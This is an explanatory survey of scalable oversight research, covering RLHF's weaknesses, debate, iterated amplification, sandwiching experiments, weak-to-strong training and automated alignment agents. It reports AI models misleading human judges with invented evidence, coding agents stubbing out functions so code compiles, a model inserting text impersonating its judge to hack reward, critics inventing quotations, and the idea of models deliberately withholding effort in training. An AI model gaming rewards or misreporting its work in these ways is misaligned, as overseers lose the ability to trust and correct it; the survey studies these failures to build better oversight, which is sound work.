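# Scalable oversight research at leading AI laboratories and the rise of government concern about AGI risk

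## The problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems at tasks where people cannot reliably judge the output unaided. It is part of alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of the research takes place at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Google DeepMind calls the field amplified oversight. These companies train their models on people's preferences. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Scalable oversight is needed because this method works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones.

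Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary considerably. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best human performance across most cognitive work, and legislators who want to restrict it have written their own definitions. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to AI surpassing the human level, and they find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030. The supervision problem can start well before AI reaches either level, because a model only has to be better than its judge at the task being judged.

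### How human judgements train a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, which makes it fluent but not yet a useful assistant. Developers could hire people to write ideal answers for it to imitate, but that is expensive, and judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. So they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Asking a person about every answer during training would cost far too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to give higher scores to the kind of answer people preferred. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

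Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three easily confused quantities. $R^*$ is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the judgment of a person with limited time and common biases, such as a preference for long, assertive or flattering answers. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's score. Training directly raises only $R^{\text{train}}$, and developers hope that $R^*$ rises with it. But the reward model learned from human judgments, so it inherits their flaws.

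Reward hacking occurs when a system's score rises but the thing the score is meant to measure does not improve. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated it with an imaginary cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If they notice that clean offices use a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. In one real case, an evolutionary algorithm tasked with producing a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer.

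Anyone who looks at the drain can see what went wrong. The failure is more worrying when the output fools the person as well as the reward model, because the person was the last check. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF causes this without anyone intending it. They had people judge the output of two small models, each with about seven billion parameters, before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. In the reading task, judges saw the passage, a question, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide. In the programming task, judges had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers already knew the right answers, so they could measure the accuracy of both the judges and the models.

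After RLHF, human judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. With a reward model built for the reading task, the judges' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than random guessing. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The trained model had selected or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the judges' tests but was still partly wrong.

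The programming result is weaker evidence than the reading result. Its training reward was based only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, which the researchers chose because hurried judges check about that much. Code that passes easy tests and does little else is close to what this reward favours. In the reading task, one of the reward models came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models, and acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. Wen and colleagues also tried an existing detection method, a probe, which is a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had been almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance here.

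These were small models, though, and the judges had limited time, unlike the readers who had determined the correct answers. The experiment shows that people short of time are easy to mislead, which is a less serious problem than being unable to find the error however long they look.

### Short of time or short of ability

The term scalable oversight has covered both problems. Amodei and colleagues used it for the first, in which the judge is competent but a full judgement takes too long to give often. Their example is a cleaning robot that ought to satisfy a user who spends hours inspecting the office. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker signals, such as visible dirt on the floor. Amodei and colleagues proposed giving the robot the true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and having it learn which quick signals predict that reward,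 and when. In the most interesting variant, the robot can also request a full judgement where one would teach it most.

By 2022 the term had taken on the second meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. More money would solve the 2016 problem but not this one, because people can no longer provide the thorough judgement that the robot was supposed to learn from. Shah and colleagues therefore aim for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the reasons behind the system's output and had unlimited time to reflect on it. No such person exists, so the methods have to approximate one, and nearly all of them use AI to do it.

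Software shows both problems at once. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, has belonged to Anthropic since December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes having Anthropic's Claude models translate all 535,496 lines of it into another programming language, Rust. He estimated that the job would take a small team of engineers a full year. The models took 11 days in May 2026, wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest, and produced a change that added about a million lines. A person reading one line a second, eight hours a day, would need about 35 working days to read those lines without pausing to think about them.

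So Sumner relied mostly on other checks. Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions that did not depend on the programming language. For each instance of Claude that wrote code, at least two more received only the change and were told to find out why it was wrong. Sumner watched the process, read samples of its output, and corrected the instructions that had produced the code when something broke. At the stage when the goal was to get everything to compile, some instances replaced troublesome functions with empty stubs. This was the same behavior as the robot closing its eyes, though it came from instructions rather than training. One edit to the reviewers' instructions stopped it within hours.

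It seems to have worked. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the new version since June and that barely anyone noticed. He works for Anthropic, but Willison (2026) found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that the new version shipped.

It was also about the most favourable case one could pick, because the old program defined correct behaviour and the tests could check for it. Most difficult work has no such standard. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted, but if a second system points to a flaw in a few particular lines, a person can quickly decide whether the flaw is real. Debate, in which two AI systems argue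 before a human judge, and methods that break a task into smaller parts both build on this idea. The obvious weakness, which Shah and colleagues raise in discussing AI monitors, is that the system doing the checking may also be misaligned and fail to report the flaws it finds.

Companies are already handing code review over to automated tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of code changes that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent. The volume of changes tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, and the share reviewed automatically rose from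 about 19 to 84 per cent. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues regard the company as unusually keen on AI, so its productivity gains are probably closer to an upper limit than to an average. Popular open-source projects look similar, however. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 code changes written by AI agents. Of the roughly 13,000 with any recorded review, 7,625 had comments only from agents, though maintainers may have read some of these without leaving a trace.

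### Testing oversight before it is needed

If judges cannot tell whether an answer is right, researchers cannot easily tell whether their method of helping the judges worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this problem, called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues turned into an experiment. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything they have written. The experts mark the result only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model that has absorbed both good research and rubbish.

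The non-experts represent people supervising a system more capable than they are, except that experts can still catch their mistakes. If the non-experts fail, the researchers change the method and try again. They want a method that works the first time on new tasks and with stronger models, so that people can eventually trust it where no expert can check the results.

Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest method they could think of, which was to let people chat with the model, an Anthropic assistant with 52 billion parameters. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many specialist subjects. The other used reading questions from QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used later. Participants had five minutes for a story that takes at least fifteen to read.

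| Percentage of answers correct | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored higher than the model did alone and higher than they did without it. They learned to trust it on facts and distrust it on arithmetic, to ask for quotations they could look up, and to start a new conversation and ask again when an answer seemed doubtful. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four people per task, after the researchers excluded one participant from each group for doing too well unaided. It also departed from the full design by using answer keys in place of experts and showing participants the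 correct answer after each question. This feedback spared them the hardest part of the real problem, which is knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use. They were poor judges of this, and were right on 81 per cent of the exam questions where their pooled confidence reached 99 per cent, the top of the scale.

This result seems to contradict the later one from Wen and colleagues. Both studies used questions from the same collection, but people did much better with a model's help in Bowman's study and worse after reading a model's arguments in Wen's. The studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, including the size of the model and the time allowed. It probably matters, though, that Bowman's participants could question the model and check what it told them, while Wen's judges read a single argument from a model trained with rewards for winning approval. If this explains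 the different results, a good deal depends on the procedure for using the model, which researchers can improve. Bowman and colleagues did not expect plain conversation to be enough for more capable systems.

### What alignment research is not

Outsiders often mistake two other kinds of safety work for alignment research, though laboratories often assign them to separate teams. Testing for dangerous capabilities measures what a malicious user could do with a model. Developers give the model tasks that represent dangerous activities, such as steps in a cyberattack, and compare its score with a threshold they set beforehand. Product safeguards keep users from such capabilities by training the model to refuse harmful requests, using classifiers to detect misuse, and restricting access. Both address the risk from malicious users. Alignment research deals with a model that acts against its developer's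 intentions when the user means no harm, for example by confidently giving a false answer that survives scrutiny, when the model has the knowledge to recognise it as false.

A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon could still cause severe harm by pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues thought developers could reasonably argue that the models of 2025 were too weak to cause such harm even if they tried, and could use capability tests to show it. They warned that this argument might not hold for much longer. Once it fails, a developer has to argue instead that it would notice harmful behaviour in time, or that training gave the model the intended goal. Both arguments need somebody who can judge what the model produces. Governments have an interest in whether anyone can do so, because one company's precautions do little to protect the public if a competitor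 skips them.

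## Debate and breaking tasks into parts

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for using AI systems to break a judgement that is too hard for a person, such as one about a very long contract, into smaller judgements that a person can make. In iterated amplification, a person divides up the question. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help evaluate an answer. In debate, two AI systems with opposed interests look for the point that the answer depends on.

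### Three proposals from 2018

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone, asks a model in training a few easier subquestions and combines the replies into an answer. The model learns to predict that combined answer directly from the question, and the improved model then answers the next round of subquestions. At first the model's replies are useless, so the person can only answer easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer these, the person can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and the model learns those too. If all goes well, the model eventually approximates the answers of an enormous team of copies of that person. Nobody has to define a good answer in advance, because the definition is implicit in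 how the person combines the replies.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. A hand-written program did the splitting, with no person involved, and the researchers acknowledged that their results gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

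Recursive reward modelling divides up the evaluation instead. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of training a model to write fantasy novels. The user would have to read a whole novel to score each attempt, so the developers first train assistants on easier jobs, such as summarising the plot or checking how a character develops, and the user scores the novels with their help. In general, the user trains agent $A_k$ with help from agent $A_{k-1}$, trained earlier on simpler work.

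The scheme works only if evaluating an output is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues expected this to hold for many tasks, though not for yes-or-no questions unless the user also wants an explanation. They also noted that if the assistants overlook some aspect of the novel, training may push that aspect in any direction. A small mistake by one agent may also cause a larger one in the next, and they left open whether errors would build up this way.

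Debate does not require the person to know how to break the task into parts. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a version in which two copies of a model see a question and each state an answer. The copies then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Neither copy is assigned a side, so both may give the same answer. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer without running the debate. The method depends on the paper's central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

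### How a dispute narrows to something checkable

A scaled-down version of one of their examples shows why the claim might be true. The question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 100. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all 100. The correct answer is 25, but one debater, the claimant, says 26. The claimant must then say how many primes are in each half of the range. The other debater, the challenger, picks the half with the false count, and they repeat the process on that half.

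| Range in dispute | Claimed number of primes | Claimant's split | Part the challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 in 89–90, 1 at 91 | 91 |

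The judge tests 91, finds that it is 7 times 13, and rules against the claimant. This took six additions and one test. Putting the extra prime somewhere else would not have saved the claimant, because a false total always requires at least one false half, and the challenger can keep picking the false half until one number is left. The claimant could have won only by starting with the correct total, 25. A range of a billion numbers would need only about 30 splits, because each split halves the range.

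Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out how far this can go. They replaced the human with a polynomial-time judge, meaning a procedure whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Without help, such a judge can decide the problems in the class P. If one AI system supplies an answer to check, the judge can decide the problems in NP, which may be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to verify. A second system that can object adds a further level, because the judge can now decide questions of the form

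$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1.$$

Here $q$ is the question and $H$ is the judge's verdict. The formula means that the claimant has some statement $x$ that wins whatever reply $y$ the challenger makes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the correct answer.

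The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge applies a procedure suited to the problem and never makes a mistake, that the question has a definite answer, and that the debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and listed ways practice could differ. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, which may not combine as simply as two halves of a count. Training might also go in circles if both copies learn honesty and forget how to expose lies, so that one can start lying again and win.

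The judge in their own small experiment was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two debaters that could see the whole image then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With their choices, the judge picked the true digit 88.9 per cent of the time. In that version, the debater arguing for a false digit had to name it at the start. When it could change its answer, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent. The debaters were search programs that could check how the judge would respond to any set of pixels, so the experiment did not test whether training produces good debaters.

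### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting example, the challenger knew which half was false. A challenger that has good reason to think the total is wrong, but cannot count the primes in either half, has to guess at every split. Over 30 splits, its chance of reaching the false number could be as low as one in a billion. Experiments with human debaters revealed this problem around 2020. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one containing a flaw that neither debater could find with a feasible amount of computation. A dishonest debater can use such arguments to avoid losing. The PSPACE theorem does not face this problem because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

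*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore limits the honest side's computing time. It treats debate as a game in which each side's payoff is the probability that the judge rules for it. Where a protocol of this kind exists, the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even against an opponent with exponentially greater resources. The guarantee still requires that the model can work out an honest argument in the time allowed. A model may know something only as a pattern learned from many examples, and Buhl and colleagues suspect that spelling out such knowledge step by step could take an enormous argument.

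In a later protocol, prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its answer into subclaims, and the challenger, now called the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The estimator can therefore doubt an argument without saying exactly where the flaw is, and the rewards are meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy. The protocol assumes stability, which means that small changes in these probabilities do not alter the conclusion. This assumption matters because few estimators could reliably tell a probability of 99 per cent from one of 99.9 per cent. If an argument needs 100 independent subclaims to be true, it has a 37 per cent chance of being sound when each subclaim has a probability of 99 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance when each has a probability of 99.9 per cent.

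According to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol returns no answer when stability fails, which is safe but not useful. They also left open whether anyone can build the debaters with polynomial-time algorithms. The prover could also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the final subclaim in a chain would miss the switch. Unlike protocols with cross-examination, prover-estimator debate cannot catch this.

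### What experiments have found

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. In early successes with language models, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see, so the judge may have benefited simply because the debaters quoted the relevant lines. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind and others gave weak judges the full question on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the gains over consultancy in those settings as weak or absent.

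Elasky and colleagues then tested newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, and in debate a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

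Debate raised this score for three of the five pairs of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash, gained 14.0 percentage points on the puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5, gained 15.7. Qwen3.5-122B, judged by a smaller Qwen model, gained 14.0 points on programming, but only 7.3 with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs, both on programming, showed no significant change.

In the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the judge tended to summarise what the critic had written. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge did its own checking for 82 per cent of its correct verdicts in consultancy and 31 per cent in debate. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

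Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The judges therefore gained from a second opinion but made little use of the back-and-forth that the theory relies on. The study measured only whether judges labelled fixed answers correctly. Training is a harder test because a model that learns from a judge's verdicts can also learn the judge's weaknesses.

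Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran that test at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge assessed it. In debate, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the judge accepted the solution less often. A third version trained on an answer key to show roughly how well the model could do.

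In the baseline, accuracy peaked early and then fell, while reward kept rising. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and 60 per cent of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. With debate, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the model kept its gains. Peak accuracy on problems held back from training was 72.6 per cent for the baseline, 74.7 per cent for debate and 77.3 per cent with the answer key, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The gain of two percentage points is modest, and avoiding the later decline probably matters more, since a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

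Debate did not work without a word limit. In preliminary runs that had none, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton's group suspects that the problems in that experiment were too easy for the model, which led Wells's group to restrict its reasoning artificially.

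A further test used a weaker judge, with its private reasoning switched off and its response limited to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver reply to the critic now helped, bringing accuracy close to what the standard judge had achieved with a single critique. So rebuttals may be useful in training even though they added nothing in Elasky's experiments. However, with the weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the solver wrote its replies in capitals and accused the critic.

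In a separate run, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. This is the most awkward result for the central claim, because recognizing the right answer was not enough to persuade the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.

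### When the gap widens

In all of these experiments the judge was only moderately weaker than the model it judged. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied larger gaps in *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025), using Elo ratings, a system from chess that estimates strength from wins and losses. If one player is rated $d$ points above another, its expected share of the points is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

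A gap of 400 Elo points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91 per cent. Elasky and colleagues summarise the study as covering debate, the party game Mafia, a game about finding backdoors in code, and a wargame. At the same Elo gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

The study concerned nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. Adding steps makes each gap in strength smaller but creates more points where the chain can fail. If each of three steps works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 73 per cent of the time. This problem is close to the question that Leike and colleagues left open in 2018. The decline that Engels and colleagues found suggests that oversight that works well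 on today's models will not automatically work on much stronger ones.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sketched a safety case to find out what debate would have to achieve before a developer could rely on it. They imagined a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours before the developers reset it. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as false results in a research paper. The case makes four claims.

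| Claim | Main support in the sketch | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play | Signs that further training brings little extra reward | No reliable way to rule out strategies that the model deliberately avoided trying |
| With such play, the system is rarely wrong | Theory about debate protocols | Little evidence that human judges are accurate enough or that stability holds |
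| The error rate stays low in use | Continued debate training on the system's real work | No replacement for settings where a few errors could do great harm |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | Isolation, regular resets and repeated checks of each paper | Subtly misleading statements could pass the checks |

None of the four claims has enough evidence yet, and Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The second claim has the most support, counting the theory and the later finding by Kenton and colleagues that debate keeps a judge accurate for longer. Their training run is also somewhat relevant to the first claim. They pitted earlier and later versions of the solver and critic against each other and found little consistent improvement after about 40 per cent of training. This could mean that the debaters were close to their best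 play or that they had stopped improving too early.

A model could also stop improving on purpose, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. For example, it might never try a good counterargument, so that training cannot reinforce it. They suggest several possible tests, such as training the critic further against an unchanged solver to see whether the solver's reward drops, but they consider the lack of a dependable test a major gap. The third and fourth claims depend mostly on how a developer uses the system. Continued training can correct errors only if a few errors cannot cause a disaster, which is why the agent in the sketch stays in an isolated data centre.

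### Tasks without an answer key

The two 2026 studies used mathematics, programming and logic puzzles because researchers could check the answers. But people would need debate most for judgements such as whether a research plan is promising or a long summary is fair. Elasky and colleagues hope a critic could help with these judgements by pointing out a hidden assumption or a flaw in an experiment, but they did not test this. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one when no definite answer exists.

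Such questions may also be hard to narrow in the way debate requires. In the prime example, the judge knew that the two halves must add up to the total, but there is no similar rule for combining the strengths and weaknesses of a research plan. Buhl and colleagues point out that researchers often rely on taste, which they may find hard to defend in explicit steps. A debate could then favour the plan that is easier to defend over the better one.

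Both 2026 studies also used AI models as judges. These judges share much of their design and training with the systems they judge, so they may not make the same mistakes as people. Buhl and colleagues propose running trial debates with human judges on questions that have known answers, and checking the judges' verdicts on questions without known answers for known biases. Such trials could show that people judge debates badly, but good results in mathematics would not prove that the same people can judge a research plan.

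## Weak-to-strong training and automated alignment research

Debate and related methods are meant to improve the judgements that people give a model during training. Weak-to-strong training is meant to produce a model that performs better than its supervisor even though those judgements will contain mistakes. This can work because a large model has already learned a great deal from text, so the supervisor may only need to show it which task to do, without being good at the task. There is a risk that the model will also learn the supervisor's mistakes.

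Researchers study this with two AI models. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor, and a strong one for a system that people can no longer check. The usual measure is performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained strong model} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

The strong ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of questions right, the ceiling is 90 per cent, and the strong model scores 80 per cent after training on the supervisor's answers. It has recovered 20 of the 30 points between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.67. A PGR of 0 means the strong model only matches its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it scores as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

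PGR does not measure the size of the gap. A supervisor at 87 per cent, a ceiling of 90 and a trained model at 89 also give a PGR of 0.67, though the model gains only two points over its supervisor. Calculating PGR requires the correct answers, so nobody can measure it on tasks that people cannot judge, which are the tasks this research is meant for.

### OpenAI's experiments of 2023

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the first paper from OpenAI's Superalignment team. They used a series of models that shared GPT-4's general design and training text but differed in size. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels.

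The experiments used three kinds of task. For the first, the researchers turned 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, into questions with two possible answers. The second was chess puzzles. In the third, the model predicted which of several ChatGPT answers people had preferred, as a reward model does in RLHF.

The larger model beat its supervisor in almost every pairing, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap. In chess, the larger model could recover more than 40 per cent when the two models were close in size, but recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. On ChatGPT preferences, it usually recovered about 10 per cent and almost never more than 20. The method did worst on this task, which was the closest to how developers train their products, and Burns and colleagues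 concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

One reason was that the strong model learned to imitate its supervisor's errors. When the gap between the models was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it did so. The researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own answers, even when they differ from the supervisor's labels. This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), described the result as a model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor.

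No method worked on every task. Training a chain of models, each labelling examples for a somewhat larger one, helped in chess but did little for the language tasks and nothing for preferences. Results on the preference task improved when the strong model was first trained on the ChatGPT answers without the human rankings. Combined with stopping training at the best point, this brought PGR to between 30 and 40 per cent, but finding that point required the correct answers.

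Burns and colleagues describe two ways their experiment might be easier than the real problem. One is that future models will have been trained on so much human writing that they can predict what a person would say, including the mistakes. A model supervised by people could therefore learn to give the answer its supervisor would give, even when it could give a better one. The strong models in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating small models, and the larger ones copied their supervisors' errors less.

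The strong models' initial training data also included human answers to many of the test questions, or to similar ones, from sources such as internet forums. Text written by people may contain no examples of an ability that no person has, so supervisors may find that ability harder to bring out. A small experiment offers some reassurance, because image models that had seen no labels during their initial training still did much better than the weak image classifier that supervised them.

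Two further differences seem important. A small model makes mistakes because it lacks ability, but human judges also have consistent biases, which a capable model could easily learn. The researchers also never used their preference predictors to train another model, so they did not test whether the predictors would withstand reward hacking.

Some later work under the same name deals with a different problem. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, want to avoid repeating expensive reinforcement learning on every new large model. They run it on a small model and measure how far it changed the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

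$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the small model gives that response. The larger model receives $\Delta$ as its reward, so it learns what the small model gained from training without copying its limitations. In one test on competition mathematics, a model that scored 56.7 per cent learned from a small model that scored 51.3. Ordinary imitation lowered the larger model's score to about 50, while the new method raised it to 63.1. The method saves work, but the small model's rewards came from mathematics problems with checkable answers. It passes on a reward that somebody already trusts, and scalable oversight research still has to find out where that reward would come from.

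### Nine agents and one score

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues from Anthropic and its fellowship programme had such agents work on weak-to-strong training itself. The team chose this problem because PGR gives the agents a single number to raise. Two of the researchers, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had worked on the 2023 paper at OpenAI.

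The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Both were small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. The main task was again to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers set a human baseline by spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23.

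Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had an isolated workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. They could not see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. After 800 combined hours of work over five days, they reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

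The comparison with people is rough. Two people working eight-hour days would put in 112 hours in a week, a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. And because the agents could submit without limit and keep whatever scored best, some of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test.

Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive. One method trained the strong model first on the half of the examples that the supervisor was most sure about and then on all of them, which gave a PGR of 0.68. A stranger method reached 0.75 by keeping the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's internal grouping of them. The rough idea is that a wrong label differs from the labels of similar examples.

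The agents did much better when each began with a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps hurt their progress, because when they chose their own steps they ran small tests of an idea before running a full experiment.

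As a fairer test, the researchers next tried two of the agents' leading methods on new tasks. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, where it roughly doubled the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

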